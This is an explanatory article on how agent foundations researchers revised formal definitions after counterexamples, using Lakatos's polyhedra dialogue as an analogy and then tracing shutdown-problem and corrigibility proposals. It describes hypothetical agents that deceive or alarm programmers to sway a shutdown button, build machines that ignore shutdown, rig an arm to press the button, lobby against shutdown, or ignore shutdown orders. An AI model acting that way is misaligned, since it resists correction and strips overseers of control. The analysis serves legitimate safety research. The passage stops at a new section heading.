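# How formal definitions in agent foundations research have been revised after counterexamples

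## What agent foundations research is, and what it means to refute a definition

Agent foundations is a branch of artificial intelligence research that looks for mathematical definitions and theorems about agents in general. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a company, a chess program, or a robot. Researchers in the field ask how an ideal agent would reason and choose, when it could trust a successor it had built, and under what conditions it would accept correction.

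The field took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In December 2014 MIRI announced a research agenda with six supporting papers on corrigibility (an agent's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down), decision theory, logical uncertainty, reasoning about smarter successors, models of the world, and the learning of human values. According to a later note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI retitled the agenda in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one, and the new title began with "Agent Foundations". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) regrouped the problems under four headings. It placed logical uncertainty under the problem of fitting a model of the world into an agent much smaller than the world, and corrigibility under the problem of handing power to a more intelligent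 successor.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues for looking for definitions before there are systems to apply them to. Soares and Fallenstein hold that justified confidence in a system requires knowing precisely what problem it should solve and why this particular system should solve it. Researchers can state the problem before the system exists, even though they can't yet explain why the system works. The paper's example is chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution that treats the game as a tree of possible moves and searches it by going down a branch and backtracking. No computer can build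 the whole tree, but a programmer without the idea of it would find it hard to say why any practical shortcut should be trusted. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar foundation for intelligence in general. They concede that applications have often come before theory, and limit their claim to applications where mistakes can kill people.

### Agents and expected utility

The usual mathematical picture of an agent starts with a list of possible actions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and probabilities express how likely each outcome is under each action. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by their probabilities:

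EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent takes the action for which this number is highest.

Suppose a delivery robot assigns utility 10 to arriving early, 7 to arriving late and 0 to never arriving. On the motorway it has an 80% chance of arriving early and a 20% chance of breaking down for good, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. On the side road it is certain to arrive late, which has utility 7, so the robot takes the motorway. If the risk of a breakdown rises to 40%, the motorway's expected utility falls to 6 and the robot takes the side road, even though its preferences among the three outcomes haven't changed.

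Demski and Garrabrant point out that the calculation assumes the outcome is a function of the action. This assumption fits someone playing a video game, who presses buttons from outside the game. The robot, however, is part of the world it reasons about, and its decision is a fact about that world. If it is in fact going to take the motorway, it is unclear what the 7 for the side road describes. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty for any agent whose program determines what it will do, and they found no existing account of what would happen if the agent acted differently that resolved it.

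Work on such questions often starts from desiderata, the properties that an adequate definition should have. Researchers state these before anyone has a definition that meets them. Someone then proposes a definition, and others look for a case that it gets wrong. Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, describes a similar routine for safety proposals, in which people make a concrete proposal, explain why it would be safe, find a counterexample to the argument, and try again. Demski observes that people who do this keep running into the same unclear words, including "agent", "optimization" and "values", so clarifying the words becomes a separate task.

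### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

Mathematicians had long been revising definitions in this way. The classic account comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is the first part of a four-part article written as a classroom dialogue. The pupils are named after Greek letters, and Lakatos uses footnotes to trace many of their opinions to real mathematicians.

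The class is studying polyhedra, solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that if such a solid has V corners (vertices), E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a pyramid on a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. The teacher presents a proof based on an idea from Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. It starts with an imaginary hollow cube with a surface of thin rubber.

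1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. One face has gone, so the total is now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same: 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Take the triangles away one by one. Each time, either one face and one edge disappear, or one face, two edges and one vertex. The total stays at 1 until a single triangle remains, and for a triangle 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

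Working backwards, the total for the whole cube must have been 2.

A pupil finds a fault in step 3. Removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes a face but no edge or vertex. The formula is still true of the cube, so the fault is only in the proof. The teacher then specifies that triangles must be removed from the boundary. A pupil finds an order of removal for which this also fails, and the teacher now claims only that some suitable order exists.

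The hollow cube, a cube with a smaller cubical hole inside, is more serious. Its surface consists of an outer cube and an inner one, so every count doubles, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier published the example in 1812–13. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, where he saw translucent crystals with an opaque crystal inside them.

One response is surrender. The pupil Gamma argues that one counterexample refutes the formula as effectively as ten, so the class should abandon it and try something new. The logic is valid, but surrender does not explain why the formula worked for so many solids.

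Delta prefers what Lakatos calls monster-barring, which means saving the claim by redefining its terms so that the counterexample no longer counts. Delta now says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid. The hollow cube has two surfaces, so it is two polyhedra, each of which satisfies the formula. Another pupil, Alpha, then joins two tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) along an edge. They form one connected surface, for which V − E + F = 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta adds a clause requiring exactly two faces to meet at every edge, and then needs another to exclude a picture frame, for which V − E + F = 0. Alpha suggests that Delta might as well define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, and then there would be nothing left to investigate. Alpha is joking, but Lakatos found much the same suggestion in the work of the nineteenth-century mathematician Richard Baltzer.

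In the second part of the article, Lakatos has the pupil Beta try exception-barring. Beta accepts the hollow cube as a real exception and restricts the claim to polyhedra without cavities. Beta then excludes tunnels because of the picture frame and adds a third exclusion because of the joined tetrahedra. Finally, Beta claims the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. Beta hardly looks at the proof while making these changes. The teacher objects that a list of exceptions grows only when somebody happens to find one, and that restricting the claim to convex polyhedra may exclude too much. In fact it does, since a cube with a shallow pyramid-shaped dent in one face is not convex but still satisfies the formula (9 − 16 + 9 = 2).

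The teacher's own method, lemma incorporation, starts from the proof. A lemma is an intermediate claim that a proof relies on. The teacher finds the lemma that the counterexample breaks and makes it a condition of the theorem. Step 1 assumes that one can flatten the polyhedron after cutting out a face. The hollow cube cannot be flattened this way, because whichever cube loses a face, the other remains a closed box. So the teacher restricts the formula to "simple" polyhedra, those that one can flatten this way. This excludes the hollow cube and keeps the dented cube, and the reason for the restriction is that the proof depends on it.

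The new version soon needs a second condition. A small cube standing in the middle of the top of a larger one gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, although the solid can be flattened. This time the fault is in step 2, because the top of the large cube forms a ring around the base of the small one, and a single diagonal across a ring does not cut it in two. The teacher therefore adds the condition that any diagonal must divide a face into two pieces.

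Lemma incorporation also leaves room for evasion. A cylinder has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, so the formula gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, not the 2 that Euler's formula requires. Yet the cylinder meets both conditions. It flattens easily once its bottom is removed, and every diagonal trivially divides a face because there are no diagonals. Alpha, who had mocked Delta's redefinitions, first calls the cylinder a joke and then insists that the condition had tacitly required at least one diagonal. The sceptical pupil Kappa asks how this differs from monster-barring, which is a fair question about any repair that someone presents as what the definition had always meant.

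The largest change comes when the proof yields a new concept, which Lakatos calls "proof-generated". Cauchy's argument does not need flat faces or straight edges once one imagines the surface as rubber. It also works for a political map on a globe, provided that no country forms a ring around another. The theorem is therefore about surfaces that can be stretched into a sphere, whether or not anyone would have called them polyhedra. The hollow cube is no longer an anomaly, because it has two separate surfaces that each contribute 2, for a total of 4. A surface with one tunnel, such as the picture frame, contributes 0, and one with two tunnels contributes −2.

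How much credit counterexamples deserve for such changes is open to dispute. The blog post *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) accepts that the formula led mathematicians to a class worth distinguishing, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere, but objects to treating proofs and refutations as the way such changes happen. Lakatos's dialogue is weak evidence on this point, because he wrote it as a "distilled" history and admits in a footnote that one pupil's account of how the concept developed is historically false.

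### Proofs, theorems, definitions and impossibility results

The hollow cube can serve as a counterexample to a proof, a theorem or a definition. It refutes Cauchy's proof as a proof about all polyhedra because step 1 fails, which anyone can check by trying to flatten it. It refutes the theorem because its vertices minus edges plus faces equal 4, not 2. Adrien-Marie Legendre defined a polyhedron in 1794 as any solid bounded by plane faces, and the hollow cube fits that definition. If it should not count as a polyhedron, the definition is too wide, but neither counting its vertices, edges and faces nor trying to flatten it will show whether it should.

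Another kind of refutation is an impossibility result, which is a proof that no definition can meet all of a given set of desiderata. Soares and Fallenstein report an example from logical uncertainty, the study of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or disproved. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an assignment with desirable properties, and in the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can approximate it. Anyone who wanted both that assignment and a way to approximate it had to give one up. The proof is not in dispute, but it does not settle which to give up, and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that it was not yet clear which properties of such an assignment were desirable or which were possible.

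Counterexamples to definitions are the hardest to settle, because they rest on a judgement about the case. In Lakatos's dialogue, the pupil Pi maintains that Legendre had only ordinary solids in mind and did not realise how much his wording covered. On this view, the critics stretched the concept, and Delta's ever longer definitions were honest attempts to say what everyone had meant. Gamma replies that the critics refuted the formula under a more interesting interpretation than Delta had imagined. Pi and Gamma can agree on every count of vertices, edges and faces and still disagree about whether the critics stretched the concept. Earlier in the dialogue, the teacher concludes that a counterexample is objective criticism only where people agree on what their terms mean.

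In a similar case from artificial intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a "universal measure of intelligence" in 2007. It scores an agent by how well it obtains reward across many environments, where the reward depends on what the agent observes. Soares and Fallenstein call the measure insightful but object that a high-scoring agent would probably seize control of its own observations instead of changing what the reward was supposed to track in the world. They conclude that a better measure must score what happens in the world. That raises a new problem, because people state their goals in terms of things like diamonds, and someone has to specify what counts as a diamond in the agent's model of physics. A defender of Legg and Hutter could accept all this and reply that the measure was about obtaining reward, at which such an agent excels. No theorem could settle this disagreement,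 because it is about which idea the definition should capture.

For polyhedra, Cauchy's proof eventually gave mathematicians a reason to prefer one concept to another. Agent foundations has few results that can do this. The introductory page *Deconfusion* calls the field pre-paradigmatic, a label derived from Thomas Kuhn for a field without shared concepts, methods or standards of success. According to the same page, its researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and should have certain provable properties. Often they can test a definition only against those intuitions.

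In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, the researcher Alex Altair describes the work as studying a real phenomenon almost entirely through mathematics, and finds it hard to see what an experiment would contribute. A commenter replies that without experiments nobody can know whether the mathematics describes anything, and that researchers could test a theory of agency on humans and existing AI models. This objection is strong when a definition is meant to describe agents, since there is reason to doubt a definition that fits neither people nor working AI systems. It is weaker when a definition is meant to set a standard, such as what an agent ought to choose, because observing what people or machines do does not show what they should have done.

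Seven cases from agent foundations are documented well enough to follow from proposal to counterexample to repair. Three concern corrigibility: an attempt to make an agent indifferent to its own shutdown, the rival definitions proposed since 2015, and a formula that its author withdrew. The other four concern logical uncertainty, theories of rational decision, agents that act on what they can prove, and natural latents. Natural latents are variables that explain the dependence between parts of a system and can be recovered from each part.

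## Corrigibility as indifference to being shut down

An agent that maximises expected utility can usually do more for its utility function while it is switched on. It therefore has a reason to resist people who want to switch it off or change its goals, even if it knows that they gave it the wrong goals. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a capable agent without this incentive. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and keep all these properties when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

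They considered two simple answers and rejected both. An agent penalized for deception still has a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of "deception" misses. Making the agent uncertain about its goals does not help if the programmers misspecified how it should resolve the uncertainty. Uncertainty can also give an agent a reason not to learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that thinks it equally likely that cakes are good and that deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it predicts that people would say cakes are good if it asked. Asking would lead it to bake one cake, worth 1, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5 by its current estimate (0.5 per death), so it doesn't ask.

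### The five desiderata

Soares and colleagues narrowed the question to the shutdown problem: how to design a capable agent that shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent or cause the request. They chose this problem because shutdown is a crude form of correction that is simple enough to treat mathematically. They did not expect anyone to fit real systems with the button they describe.

The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt to write down their own goals, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown one, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single utility function U that meets five desiderata:

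1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues take U_S, the utility function for shutdown, as given, which they admit is unrealistic. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the site first could keep parts of the agent running for days.

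The model has three steps. The agent takes an action a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action a₂, which may be to shut down. The agent can manipulate the programmers only through a₁.

### Why a fixed reward for shutting down fails

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that the agent can get 10 from U_N if it carries on working, and that the chance of a press is 50%. It could deceive the programmers, which costs 1 unit of U_N and cuts the chance of a press to 10%. Or it could alarm them, which also costs 1 unit and raises the chance to 90%. Its expected utility depends on the reward that U_S gives for shutting down:

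| Reward for shutting down | Work normally | Deceive the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With a reward of 0, the agent deceives the programmers to keep them from pressing the shutdown button, and with a reward of 20, it alarms them into pressing it. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that for any action that lowers the chance of a press at some loss in U_N, some reward is low enough to make the agent take it (Theorem 1), and that for any action that raises the chance at some loss in U_N, some reward is high enough (Theorem 2). They consider a high reward potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it.

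A reward of 10 works in this example because the agent then expects the same utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. Keeping the two utilities equal is difficult. If the agent wins the lottery, it can achieve much more by staying on, so the old reward is too low. The programmers may not know the right reward even at the start.

### The correcting term

The repair adapts an idea from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a person ready to detonate explosives to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first, but it would have no reason to do so if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as its success. Armstrong added a correcting term to the utility function to make the AI indifferent between two outcomes of a chance event, then wired the explosives to that event. The method works even if nobody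 understands the rest of the utility function.

Soares and colleagues applied the correction to the button itself. If nobody presses it, U equals U_N. If somebody does, U equals U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the average of U_N over the cases in which the agent takes a₁ and nobody presses the button. Adding this average compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down, and subtracting the average of U_S removes whatever the agent would have gained from a press.

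The correction depends only on the first action, so it cannot affect the choice of the second. After a press, the agent picks whichever a₂ is best according to U_S, and shuts down (Theorem 3). Before a press, let *p* be the chance that one follows a₁. Then

E[U; a₁] = (1 − *p*) × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + *p* × (E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁))

The terms in U_S cancel, leaving E[U_N | no press; a₁] in both halves, so the whole expression reduces to that quantity. Since *p* has disappeared, the agent will not give up any of this conditional average of U_N to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). It chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed nobody would press the button, and if nobody does, it goes on maximising U_N (Theorem 5).

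This definition satisfies desideratum 1 and, on a reasonable reading, desideratum 5. It also rules out the kinds of deception and provocation in the table. Soares and colleagues then gave two counterexamples to their own definition.

### Machinery that ignores the button

The agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. It can make the machines stop when someone presses the button, at a small cost in time and computing power. Suppose that this costs 1 unit of U_N, and that U_S assigns −1,000,000 to a shutdown in which the machines keep running:

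| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Average U_N if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Average U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f(a₁) | 99 | 1,000,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The correction fully makes up for the million units, so the agent avoids the extra effort and builds machines that nobody can stop. More generally, Theorem 6 shows that the agent prefers the action that is better for U_N, however small the advantage and however bad the action is for U_S. This violates desideratum 4.

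*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares the agent to a gambler who must divide $100 between a red box and a blue one before a coin flip decides which box the gambler keeps. The casino promises to adjust the blue box to match the red one, so the gambler puts everything in the red box. The agent likewise puts all its effort into the case where nobody presses the shutdown button. If it is coordinating drones around the world, it will do nothing in advance to make sure the drones can land safely after a shutdown.

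The repair fails because it does what it was meant to do, which is to make the agent act exactly like a U_N-maximiser before a press. A true U_N-maximiser would take the extra unit, so the agent cannot give up that unit to keep its machines obedient. Soares and colleagues concluded that desiderata 4 and 5 are in tension, and that it was unclear how many resources an agent should devote to preserving its shutdown behaviour. Setting no limit would be a bad answer, since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

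### The coin and the arm

In the other counterexample, someone is about to toss a fair coin. U_N is 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch or build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If it watches, the coin has no connection with the button. Among the cases with no press, half are heads and half are tails, so

E[U; watch] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

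If it builds the arm, every toss that lands tails leads to a press. The only cases without a press are those where the coin lands heads, so

E[U; arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but when it does, the arm presses the button and the agent receives U_S plus the correction. The correction subtracts the average of U_S and adds the average of U_N over the cases with no press. The average of U_N is now 10, because the arm presses the button after every tails and so leaves only heads in that average. The agent therefore gets 10 for heads and an expected 10 for tails.

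This violates desideratum 3. In the reverse case, where an arm already presses the button after heads, the agent violates desideratum 2 because it will want to remove the arm, which raises its expected utility from 0 to 5. The behaviour gets worse with longer odds, as an agent could stake everything on a very unlikely success and arrange for the button to be pressed after every other result. If it cannot reach the button, it could commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that the programmers press it. If it expects the programmers to shut it down after some great success, it has a reason to change the programmers.

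The example is consistent with all six theorems. Under Theorem 4, the agent will not sacrifice E[U_N | no press; a₁] to influence the button, but building the arm raises that quantity from 5 to 10. Soares and colleagues had warned that many manipulative actions might fall outside the pattern their theorems cover, and building the arm is one such action. The example does show that the correcting term fails to define what the programmers wanted, and nobody has defended the term by denying that building the arm counts as manipulation.

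Soares and colleagues thought this fault might be repairable. The agent treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as if it prevented the bad luck. Critics have long made the same complaint about evidential decision theory, a rule for choosing actions by what they indicate about the world, whether or not they cause it. An agent that chose actions by what they would cause might not make this mistake. Soares and colleagues were less hopeful about the method itself, because compensating the agent for a worse shutdown is central to how it balances the two cases.

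### Repairs that use counterfactuals

Armstrong's 2010 version had a safeguard that the 2015 formula lacks. The chance event was meant to be something like a quantum measurement, with a fixed probability that the AI could not alter, so no arm could tie it to the result of a coin toss. The drawback of this safeguard is that the AI behaves as if the explosives will not go off, even if that is extremely unlikely, and would bet on this at terrible odds. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's version still makes an agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

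Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, developed several variants. Their example is a robot meant to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serve drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for serving someone who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone who doesn't. It also loses 1 if it asks for identification, or if a human who checks 1% of guests at random finds a mistake. The robot gives wristbands to everybody, including children, because it can then sell more drinks. Its expected reward is 0.99, compared with about 0.5 if it gave them only to people who look like adults.

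One remedy is to reward the robot according to whether the guest *would* have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot cannot change whether that is true, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. In the shutdown case, the agent's goal would depend on whether the programmers would have pressed the button if the agent had followed some default plan. But then actually pressing the button would not affect the agent's goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this method is no use to people who want real control over the agent.

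Another remedy is to count drinks only for guests whom the human checks. The robot cannot influence which guests are checked, and it never knows for certain that a guest went unchecked. It therefore behaves as if the human will check everyone, and serves only the guests it believes to be adults. This remedy needs a suitable event that the robot cannot influence, and it brings back the problem with bets. As Armstrong and O'Rourke explain, an agent whose reward is constant whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds.

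Their third method is closest to the 2015 formula. It adds a correction when the agent switches from one reward to another, calculated from the situation the agent has actually reached. In the coin case, if the arm presses the button after tails, the agent receives what it could still have achieved after tails, which is 0. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. A commenter on the post *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, which proposes another variant, also attributes the problem with the arm to the conditional version of indifference and considers the causal version free of it.

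The correction is fragile, though, because an agent could delete it from its own reward without expecting to gain or lose anything, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out. They also regard indifference as weaker than corrigibility, since a corrigible agent would actively help people correct it.

### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman tried to make such a correction persist. The paper's simulated agent runs a car factory. Each petrol car is worth 2 before the button is pressed and −2 afterwards, while each electric car is always worth 1. The agent knows that people will press the button at the end of the sixth time step. In each step, it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

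Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any power to do so. Holtman's correction is the value of continuing from the present state under the normal reward, minus the value of continuing under the shutdown reward. With it, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, without lobbying, at every level of lobbying power shown. An agent with the 2015 formula did lobby, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the simulated agent can be certain that a button press is coming. The average over cases with no press is then undefined, and Holtman somewhat arbitrarily set it to zero.

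Holtman also changed the model of the agent by putting its utility function inside the world. Soares and colleagues had placed it outside, where nothing could alter it. Holtman's agent has to consider what a successor with a different function would do, and it judges the result by its current function. This gives it a reason to protect that function, including the part that governs shutdown. Holtman adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent maintain the equipment it will need after the shutdown button is pressed, and a further penalty that makes it do so.

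Holtman concludes that the agent can meet all six desiderata, and formally proves desiderata 1 and 5. Another proof shows that the agent has an incentive to protect its shutdown reward function, which supports the part of desideratum 4 about successors. The proofs assume, among other things, that the agent can always preserve its reward function while acting optimally. For desiderata 2 and 3, Holtman relies on engineers making tampering with the button require a lot of resources. If disabling the button raises production by even 1%, the agent will disable it or press it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a similar weakness in a cruder scheme, where the system receives compensation for what it would expect on reaching the point of shutdown. The system may still have a reason to avoid reaching that point.

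The arm also remains a problem. In one simulation, a single action both builds the arm and takes a gamble. A win doubles that step's production to 20 cars, while a loss produces none and makes the arm press the button. The agent with the 2015 formula took the gamble at every chance of winning tested, from 30% to 70%. Holtman's agent decided based only on the odds, taking the gamble at 60% and 70% and being indifferent at 50%. It no longer gains anything from the arm, but it is indifferent to building one, so it fails desideratum 3 unless building the arm reduces its utility.

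Desideratum 4 is only partly met. The added penalty stops the agent from building a second petrol-car line that nobody can stop, but not from building an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that an advanced agent will usually want to keep control of its sub-agents for its own purposes. The agent also plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button. In one run, it gave up production in the sixth step to improve the petrol line and never used the improvement.

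Holtman found another fault by examining the proof. One step required the world to behave in the same way whichever reward function the agent contained. If it didn't, the agent could build a device that sabotages electric-car production when it detects the pure shutdown reward function. Because the agent always contains the full combined function, the device would go off only in the hypothetical calculation of what the agent could earn under the shutdown reward. That lowers the amount subtracted from the agent's compensation, so the agent builds the device and then lobbies for the button to be pressed earlier.

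Lakatos's teacher turned the broken step of a proof into a condition of the theorem. Holtman already had the condition, used it to find a counterexample, and then rewrote the correction so that the proof no longer needed the condition. Even so, the list of six desiderata was incomplete. The second version of the paper refers to later work by Holtman in which an agent that meets all six still lobbies for other reasons.

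### Indifference and sensible bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* explains why bad bets kept recurring. Its proof concerns two conditions on an agent that pursues a utility function U and should be indifferent to whether some event, such as its own shutdown, happens.

- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions leave the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
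- **Weak indifference:** if one action has a higher expected U than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers it, whatever the two actions do to the event's probability.

In the example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care who wins. It sends a courier to one of the two countries with a bet on the outcome. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He also argues for peace so persuasively that the country he visits will probably surrender, which leaves it with only a 10% chance of winning.

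| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane betting requires the agent to bet on Southland, since 0.8 is more than 0.1. But weak indifference requires it to prefer sending him to Southland with that same bet, which pays 0.1 more whoever wins. Once he is going to Southland, sane betting requires a bet on Northland. Weak indifference then requires the agent to prefer sending him to Northland with a bet on Northland, which again pays 0.1 more. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, in which it prefers each option to the one before.

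The proof assumes that the agent has no circular preferences and that U assigns different values to at least two outcomes. It also requires both conditions to hold in every decision problem, including ones constructed like this. Under those assumptions, no agent can satisfy both conditions.

The 2015 agent satisfies weak indifference, so it must sometimes bet badly. Suppose that it wants paperclips and can make a secret bet on its own shutdown. It gains one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses a million if somebody does. It will accept even if a press is almost certain, because it considers only the cases in which nobody presses the button. Holtman does not discuss such bets, but the car-factory agent appears to fail differently, by having a reason to disable the button. Its correction does not cancel reasons that come from the normal reward, and a large stake on the button would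 be one.

The post recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions in a limited and harmless way. One commenter would give up the condition called sane pure bets. Suppose an AI is meant to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies with their cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes everyone love the AI and never want to shut it down. Under either plan, there is almost no chance that anyone presses the shutdown button, and the virus works sooner, so an agent that satisfies sane pure bets would prefer the virus. The commenter proposes comparing what would happen if the button were pressed with what would happen if it weren't, regardless of what the agent had done to make either more likely.

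Another commenter objects to indifference itself, arguing that a corrigible agent should *want* to shut down when its users want it to. A respondent points out that if such an agent also had reasons to keep running, it would have an incentive to influence what its users want. It could keep them content by being helpful, or by letting them believe it was helpful.

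## Rival definitions of corrigibility since 2015

An agent that wants to shut down whenever people want it to must have a goal that refers to those people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives such a goal. Its robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is, so it treats the human's use of the off switch as information about it. Later researchers changed other parts of the 2015 framework, including the list of requirements, the preferences an agent may have, and how its objectives combine.

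### A robot that is unsure what people want

In the game, the robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan immediately, bypassing the human. It can propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which has utility 0. The human knows the plan's utility, but the robot does not.

Suppose the robot thinks that the plan has utility 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

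| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 |
| Propose the plan and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |

Waiting is better by 4, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad. In general, if π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan with utility U, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ, the robot's incentive to defer to the human, is never negative if the human always chooses correctly. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad (Theorem 1). The robot needs no special reward for shutting down, and it has no reason to switch itself off.

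The result depends on how closely the human's use of the switch is tied to the value of the plan. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would act immediately. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot stops deferring once *e* exceeds 0.4. Not deferring is sometimes the right behaviour. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

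A robot that is certain a plan is good does better by acting than by waiting for a human who sometimes errs. If the plan is worth 10, acting gives 10, while waiting for a human who errs 1% of the time gives 9.9. Designers cannot prevent this simply by adding uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants does less good, and that the loss grows with the number of plans it can choose from. They also note that a robot with another way of learning about the human's utility might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to go ahead.

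The robot's certainty may also be mistaken, as in the counterexample in Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game). A robot chooses between an action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead. That is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the human says about θ can change the robot's choice. It ignores an order to shut down, and if θ is 1 the human loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases.

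Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders. This works until the robot finds a way to avoid the state in which the button operates, which it does to eliminate the risk that the human will press the button by mistake. Milli and colleagues had earlier proposed a safeguard in which the robot follows orders for a trial period and acts independently only if its model has predicted those orders well. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Because the two actions look the same to the robot, it sees the human order the same action every time, predicts the orders perfectly, and passes the test.

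The examples are consistent with Theorem 1, which assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about what the human's utility might be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left mistaken beliefs to later work. But the examples count against the game as a definition of corrigibility, because people want a shutdown button mainly in case the programmers have made a mistake. Carey prefers a small, verified shutdown module that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove, and thinks it could feasibly be described within the same framework.

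### Obedience, vigilance and caution

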